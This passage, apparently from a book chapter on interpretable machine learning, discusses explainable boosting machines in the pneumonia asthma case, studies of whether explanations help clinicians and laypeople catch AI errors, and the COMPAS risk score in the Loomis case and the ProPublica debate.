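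Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released a free version of this kind of model, called the *explainable boosting machine*, in *InterpretML*. "Boosting" refers to the repeated small corrections. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still presents it as a leading example of a model that people can read, with accuracy comparable to that of popular black boxes.

### Adding up one patient

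Suppose the patient is an 86-year-old man with asthma, no cancer and a temperature of 41.6 °C. About one in ten patients in the data died, which gives baseline log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The scores below for age and temperature follow Caruana and colleagues' description of their curves. The scores for asthma and cancer are invented, and the example assumes that the remaining 52 terms add nothing.

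| Term | Patient's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.30 |
| Age and cancer together | 86, no cancer | +0.05 |
| Total | | −1.10 |

The model converts the total into a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^1.10), which is 25%. The fever matters most because it adds a full point, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A doctor can see that the model lowered this man's risk because he has asthma. As with the points card, this sum is a faithful local explanation, and the 56 curves and grids are the global one.

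### What the readable model cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues trained the pneumonia model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also trained models on a much larger set of hospital records, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. They report these AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
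| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The random forest and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The additive model with pairs did slightly better than both on pneumonia and about as well as the better of them on readmission. The comparison does not include the neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the additive model. They give no additive result for the dataset on which the network had done better by 0.09, so their paper does not show that a readable model could have matched it there. Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate in general.

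### Inspecting, questioning and editing

The additive model found the asthma pattern again, but this time a doctor could see it on a graph. The hospital could then act on it before using the model to decide whom to admit or send home.

Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more treatment, and noted that nobody in the original project had spotted either pattern. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently treated that whole range as normal and entered 0, as they did when nobody had measured the heart rate. The recorded value was 0 for 91% of patients.

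If the hospital decides that a curve is wrong, it can set the curve to zero or redraw it. In the example, setting the asthma score to zero raises the man's risk from 25% to 31%, and changing it to +0.30 raises the risk to 38%. Someone with medical knowledge has to choose the score, because the data include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care and so can't show which score is right.

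Setting a curve to zero is safer than deleting the feature and retraining the model. The software centres every curve so that its average score across patients is zero, so the hospital can remove one without making the model's predictions too high or too low overall. If the hospital instead retrained the model without asthma, related features such as wheezing could take on the same protective effect, and the hospital would have to find the fault again in a less obvious place.

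Any doctor would question a model that rates asthma as protective, but a mistake in the model's grid combining blood sodium with blood urea would be much easier to miss.

### What a curve leaves open

A curve shows how the model uses a feature, but people easily mistake it for the feature's effect on patients. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement around 65 may have changed people's activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say the jumps could come from chance patterns in the data or from other variables, including unmeasured ones.

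Correlated features also make the scores harder to interpret. One patient in the readmission data had been an inpatient 40 times in total, including 19 times in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The model gave these four features scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21. The features overlap heavily, since a stay last month counts towards all four. A model that gave more of the score to one and less to another could make nearly the same predictions. The 0.30 for the last year is therefore exactly what the model added, but a poor measure of how much that year mattered. Training in small steps reduces this problem but does not remove it. Charran (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warns that explainable boosting machines can also include spurious pairs involving redundant features, or let one feature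 dominate all the pairs.

A model may also have too many curves to read. The readmission model had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by how much they raise or lower a given patient's risk, and often fewer than 100 matter. An analyst with enough time could read that many, but according to Miller's survey, people usually want only one or two causes.

Curves are also readable only if the features are, and a curve for the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits an image model in two. One part scores a knee X-ray on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and the other grades the arthritis from those scores alone. Its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, against 0.44 for an ordinary network, and a radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is only a blemish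 can correct that score and get a new grade. But a score may not measure only the concept it is named after. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), a model whose two parts were trained together with only one concept graded X-rays better than a model given that concept's true value. Its score must therefore have carried other information about the grade. On bird photographs, the paper's heat maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, although *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that this dataset gives every bird of a species the same labels. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used random strings of letters as concepts, and a common type of concept model still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly. Both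 parts of that model were linear, so together they were equivalent to a single calculation that could ignore the concepts. With a non-linear step added, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when the concepts were irrelevant. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting only some of the concepts can make the prediction worse, which is a problem for a radiologist who has time to check only two or three.

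### Do people use what they can see?

Caruana and colleagues did not test whether doctors make better decisions with a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on a simpler case, with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

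The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Two groups had a model with two features, two had a version with eight, and the last had no model. Only one group in each pair could see the model's formula. All four groups with a model saw the same prediction for eleven of the twelve apartments, so differences between them came from how the researchers presented the model. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

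People who saw the two-feature formula were better than the others at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments). But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature version with its formula hidden (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on average by copying it.

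To see whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gave a price of $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for the bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price in their own estimates than people who could not (p = 0.003), even though the formula showed how much the bathrooms added. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

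The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again did worse if they saw the formula (p < 0.001), but with it there was no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a decision aid should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and show the model's workings only on request.

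These were laypeople pricing apartments with a very simple model. Doctors know far more about pneumonia than most people know about New York property, but they would also have 56 curves and grids to look at instead of two numbers, so the result might or might not hold in a hospital. The researchers did benefit from being able to read the model. They saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms, and built their test around that. They had time to look for cases where the model would fail. A hospital also has time to do this when it reviews a model before using it, but a doctor with a patient waiting does not.

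## Clinicians shown an AI diagnosis: do explanations improve decisions

Regulators hope that explanations will help doctors catch a model's mistakes. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. They describe a randomised trial of this idea, published in *JAMA* in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan.

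### The trial

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each worked online through nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways), or more than one of these. The clinicians judged each disease separately, and their accuracy was the share of these judgements that were right.

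According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, to measure how well the clinicians did on their own. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see an explanation, a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

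The researchers deliberately biased the models used for three of the vignettes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary of the trial. One of these models rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps revealed these biases by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

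Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they saw the AI's predictions.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, or 64% with heat maps. Healthcare Dive reports the difference as 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The main problem was that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

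The participants were younger than average for their profession, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Clinicians might be more careful with a real patient, but they might also be more rushed.

### Why the heat maps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that she had expected clinicians to notice the models' fault in the heat maps and stop relying on the predictions. She said the team had made the fault obvious, with the models focusing entirely on areas that had nothing to do with the disease.

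These heat maps were faithful in the sense that they showed what the biased models had used. But to benefit from one, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone is irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, conclude that the score was worthless for this patient, and then judge the patient as if she had never seen the score. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps people failed at.

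Even a clinician who took all of them would have learned nothing new about the patient's lungs. In the husky experiment, heat maps helped students spot a bad classifier, but the students could see for themselves which animal was in the picture, so they only had to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to judge the patient, and without any AI they were right 73% of the time. Rejecting a biased prediction could at best return them to that accuracy.

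A model's bias against old people is also a pattern across many patients. A developer who looks at a hundred heat maps may notice that the maps highlight the bones whenever the patient is over 80, but a clinician with one 85-year-old patient has only one map to look at.

### Measuring overreliance

People *overrely* on a model when they follow its output even though it is wrong, which medical researchers often call automation bias. Doctors can overrely on a model even when it makes them more accurate. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly and a model diagnoses 90. If she copies all the model's answers, her accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but she catches none of its ten mistakes.

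The *JAMA* trial measured overreliance by showing clinicians predictions from models the researchers knew to be biased. Another way is to ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. The advice came from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and textbooks, uses a language model to choose an answer, and shows the passages the answer cites. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

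Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how they had used the advice, Chanda and colleagues looked at the cases where following it or ignoring it made the difference between a right and a wrong answer:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | What the physician should do | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Switch to CORA's answer | 110 (64.3%) |
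| Right | Wrong | 48 | Keep their own answer | 31 (64.6%) |

Using the advice perfectly would score 100% in both rows. Always copying CORA would score 100% in the upper row and 0% in the lower one, and always ignoring it would do the reverse. The physicians' scores fell in between, so they did not follow CORA blindly, but when they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer about a third of the time.

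But once Chanda and colleagues took the citations into account, they found that physicians were more likely to follow CORA, whether it was right or wrong, if a cited passage seemed to support its answer. When CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA, but in 8 of 23 if one did.

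These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in a passage. A citation is also a different kind of explanation from a heat map, because it offers evidence for the answer instead of describing how the model reached it.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations in ordinary language. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The overall measure of appropriate reliance improved, but the paper warns against concluding that people had got better at telling right advice from wrong. In a smaller experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*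 (2026), people saw the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. When the AI was wrong, they were right about a third of the time, and the explanation did not change that.

### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing what they do with it. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users and found that many relied on questionnaires about how understandable, trustworthy or satisfying the explanations were. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, includes a survey of 97 clinicians about heat maps made with Grad-CAM. The clinicians rated the maps highly for understandability and trust, but a survey can't show whether the maps would have improved their diagnoses.

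People's opinions of AI advice can also differ from what they do with it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but still relied on it.

Some people hardly read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people online predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, which came with an explanation in most groups, and then made a final choice. To test attention, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who should have followed it didn't. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the step that showed the AI's suggestion. Accuracy still rose from 65.5% for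 first choices to 72.3% for final choices.

The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest question, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. They may well have read the explanations more carefully when they had a reason to. But people who only glance at an explanation can still truthfully report that they were glad to have it.

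### What later studies found

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) later confirmed, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, that wrong AI predictions make clinicians' decisions worse. They asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with respiratory failure. On the cases the model got wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were right when clinicians had no AI, and 50% were right when they saw its predictions.

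That study did not test explanations. It hid the model's wrong predictions and instead showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Accuracy was then 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. A hospital would also find this method hard to copy, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

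Other evidence also suggests that explanations add little to a good model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with heat maps added. Only the first increase was significant. Training does not seem to stop doctors from following wrong advice either. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had taken an AI literacy course still showed automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis.

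Some studies report benefits. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they were given explanations. The review also lists this experiment among three in which reliance on the system was sometimes linked to overreliance or similar biases. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they looked at the same scans a second time with heat maps. This is weak evidence because the study had no comparison with a second look without heat maps.

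The effect also depends on who receives the explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study, also by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These findings are compatible because beginners can learn more from a good explanation but are also less able to recognise a bad one.

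### Teams, commitment and cheap checks

Hospitals that keep a doctor in charge of a model's output usually hope that the two together will do better than either alone. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), using tasks such as judging whether a product review was positive. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

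A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues points the same way. It pooled 370 results on decisions that people made with AI, in medicine and elsewhere. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that about half of the results involved explanations, and that these did not significantly improve decisions. Explanations may still help with some tasks, but an average over so many different ones makes it hard to argue that they help by default. In Chanda and colleagues' study, too, physicians helped by CORA were no more accurate than CORA alone.

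One possible remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, including asking people for their own decision first. According to Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's answer with an explanation did, but people liked them less. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preference might therefore pick the version that leads to more mistakes.

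Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also recommended having people commit to an answer before they see the model's, based on their apartment experiments. This does not fully protect them, though. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered before they saw CORA's diagnosis, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors got the AI's opinion either before or after making their own assessment. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

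Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that overreliance is partly a choice, because checking the AI takes effort and people weigh that effort against what they gain by catching a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. They tested this with mazes. Solving a large maze takes time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see whether the line runs through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard enough.

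A heat map on a chest X-ray is harder to check than the line through the maze. To find out whether a highlighted patch of lung shows pneumonia, a doctor has to read the X-ray, as she would have done without the AI. CORA's passages seem more like the line, since a physician can read a few sentences faster than she can search a textbook. The citations made it easy for physicians to feel they had checked an answer, but many passages were about the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer was correct, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

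### What an explanation has to add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could improve a particular decision. In one of their examples, a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 if she orders one and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders one and the patient is healthy, and a fixed value in between, say 0.5, if she orders none. If she knows only that 40% of her patients have the disease, a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.5, so the best she can do is 0.5.

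Now suppose that half of the patients have a faint shadow on their X-rays. Of those with the shadow, 70% have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. An ideal doctor orders biopsies for the patients with the shadow, which scores 0.7, and none for the others, which scores 0.5. Her average is 0.6, so the X-rays are worth 0.1 to her. Guo and colleagues write this as

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

where R(X) is the best possible average score for someone who has the features X, and R(∅) is the best possible score for someone who knows only how common the disease is. If Δ is close to zero, no explanation is likely to be of much use, and researchers can find that out before they recruit a single doctor.

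Software computes an explanation from the features and the prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the patient. An ideal doctor, who already makes perfect use of the X-ray, would gain nothing from it. A heat map that marks the shadow can help only a doctor who would otherwise have overlooked or misjudged it. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure how much value remains after accounting for the decisions people make without explanations, and how much people's scores actually improve when they get one.

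An explanation can help only if it gives people something they lack and can use. Guo and colleagues applied this test to two earlier experiments.

In one of them, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. They were bad at this. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value in the text, so explanations could add a lot. Showing people two similar reviews raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, and highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised it by 10 points.

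The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used reviews of beers and books. Most people can already tell whether a review is favourable, and the explanations contained almost no information that people had not used. Guo and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. They say their method would have predicted this failure, although they applied it only after the results were known.

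In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, but they may have made people read more carefully or accept the AI's answer more often. The margins of error for the random and LIME highlights overlap, so it is unclear how much of LIME's 10-point gain came from the particular words it highlighted.

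The account still helps to make sense of the *JAMA* trial. The biased models' heat maps showed something the clinicians didn't know, that the score did not come from the lungs. But the second half of the condition was not met, because the clinicians could not, or at least did not, use this information. Guo and colleagues point out that information about a model can be valuable even if it reveals nothing about the case, for instance by showing that the model is unreliable. A plain warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 would have made explicit what the heat maps showed only indirectly, but somebody would have had to find the bias first.

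### Do clinicians need explanations at all?

Some people conclude that medicine should care more about evidence that a model is accurate than about explanations of how it reasons. The philosopher Alex London made this case in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. Many convincing theories about why a treatment should work have also turned out to be false.

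Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that doctors can't use current methods to judge whether a particular decision is right. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model but not which feature of that area mattered, so a doctor is likely to assume it was the one she would have looked for. They recommend testing models thoroughly on patients from many places, and think explanations are more useful to developers and auditors than to doctors at the bedside.

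*From Algorithm to Bedside* gives clinicians seven questions to ask about an AI tool, none of which is about how the model arrived at its output. The questions include whether researchers tested the tool on similar patients, what they compared it with, and who bears the consequences when it is wrong.

However, validation can miss problems too. Testing the pneumonia models on held-back patients, for example, would not have exposed the asthma problem. London could reply that the hospital should instead run a trial in which doctors act on the model's advice, which would be much better evidence. But even a perfect trial only shows how well a model does on average, and a doctor has to decide whether her patient is an exception.

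*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example of how an explanation could improve a decision. Deasy and colleagues built a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using a large number of variables from hospital records. One of the strong predictors was a visit from a priest, which makes sense on average, since hospitals often call a priest when someone is dying. But if a devout patient's priest visits him every week, a doctor who sees "priest's visit" among the main reasons for his high risk can discount it, because she knows the visits are routine. The reason is in words and she can check it in seconds, which helps her decide how to use the score. Accuracy figures from other patients would not show her that this prediction relied on the priest's visit.

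A doctor who prescribes lithium can watch how the patient responds and change the dose, but if she sends a patient home because a model wrongly classified him as low risk, she may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Clinicians also have to explain their decisions to patients. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations preserve clinicians' discretion and let them involve patients in decisions. It cites studies of tools that estimate the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, in which a list of the patient's own risk factors helped clinicians interpret the result, trust it, and explain it to the patient. It says explanations matter most in poorer countries, where doctors often can't order another test or ask a specialist. A wrong but convincing explanation could also do the most damage there, because doctors have so little else to check it against.

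Whether explanations improve decisions may depend on the stakes. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review which concluded that an accurate model nobody understands is acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification. That division seems reasonable, but it only covers when a doctor needs an explanation, not whether the available ones are any good. Much of the evidence in favour of explanations measures trust and acceptance, which are poor signs that a doctor can tell an exception from the rule.

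Because doctors must answer to their patients, it is also more important that the explanation is true. Suppose the biased model in the *JAMA* trial rates pneumonia as likely in an 85-year-old man, and he asks his doctor why he needs antibiotics. The true answer is that the model rates pneumonia as likely in everyone his age. But the explanation his doctor has is an X-ray with some bones highlighted, and if she tells him that the computer found something on it, he will probably believe her.

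## The COMPAS risk score in court: explain a black box or replace it

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

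Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing because he could not examine how COMPAS had scored him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use such scores.

### What Loomis could check

COMPAS scores a person's risk from their criminal file and an interview. Its report rates three risks from 1 to 10, each shown as a bar: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also listed 21 questions about his criminal record with their answers, such as how many times he had been arrested before (12), so he could point out any mistakes.

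Loomis could not see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, because its maker, Northpointe, treats the method as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also said that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender.

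The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided that the defendant had enough information to challenge his COMPAS scores. He had the same report as the judge, could check the answers used to calculate the scores, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The court also cited Northpointe's guide, which says that the scores depend largely on criminal history.

This assumes that a defendant who knows the inputs and the output can challenge a mistake, but a case in New York suggests otherwise. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes how Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. If COMPAS had used a points card like the bank's, he could have recalculated his score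 with the correct answer.

### What the court allowed

Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and what conditions to set. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits may be hard to follow, because a judge who decides that someone can't live safely in the community has often decided to send that person to prison.

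Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
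- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to be cautious but no way to apply them to a particular defendant. For example, if COMPAS overestimates the risk posed by some minority offenders, the judge can't tell whether the defendant is one of them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem" and that the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the justices' questions. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it over her objection. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

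The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he would have given the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. But the judge's statement was also a post-hoc explanation, and nobody could test it by having him decide the case again without seeing the score. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

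### Secret but not complicated

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret, not because it is complex. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if Northpointe published it. The documentation gives the formula for the violence score:

violence score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

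Each *w* is a weight, which may be different for each term, but the documentation does not give the values. The last three terms are subscales, which combine questionnaire answers in ways that Northpointe has not disclosed either. Otherwise, the formula is about as simple as the bank's card. LIME and similar methods help explain complex models, so a court does not need them for a model that the company could print.

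COMPAS would not be easy to use even if it were published. It needs more than 130 inputs, many of which people have to type in. If each input independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will have at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

Simple, public scores can go wrong too. Rudin and her co-authors mention a defendant in California whose criminal history was entered incorrectly into a simple scoring system. He was released before trial and murdered a bystander.

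### ProPublica and the question of race

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated higher-risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk.

ProPublica also tried to find out whether COMPAS itself treated black people differently. It fitted a regression, a formula that predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and other features. Race had a large weight in this formula, and ProPublica concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age with similar records.

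Rudin and colleagues dispute this conclusion because they think the formula handled age incorrectly. They looked at people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first. These people should have the lowest possible scores for their age. If COMPAS subtracted a fixed amount for every year of age, as its documentation implies, a graph of their scores by age would be a straight line, but it was a curve. The general score fell by 0.056 a year until about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

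Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica's formula assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. A straight line fitted to a curve like this will be too low for the youngest people, and black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger than white ones. The formula could make up the difference by adding points for race, even if COMPAS does not. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age curve and used machine learning to predict the rest of the score, including race barely improved the predictions. Their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it.

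ProPublica's formula approximated COMPAS, and an approximation can match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, a second model could predict the first model's outputs fairly well from race and produce the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". However closely the two models' outputs matched, that explanation would be false of the first model, which does not use race.

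Rudin and colleagues were also outsiders, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their account. They had none of the 22 questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, some of which may be closely related to race. Their analysis therefore shows that ProPublica's inference was weak, but not that COMPAS ignores race or its proxies. They also found that the scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, contrary to the guide that the Wisconsin court had cited. They may have been wrong, since their data were incomplete, but the court could not check the guide either.

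A later paper, *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", which is too sweeping. The difference in error rates does not depend on the regression, and other researchers reproduced it from the same data. They dispute whether the difference shows bias, given that black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records on average.

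### A model that fits on an index card

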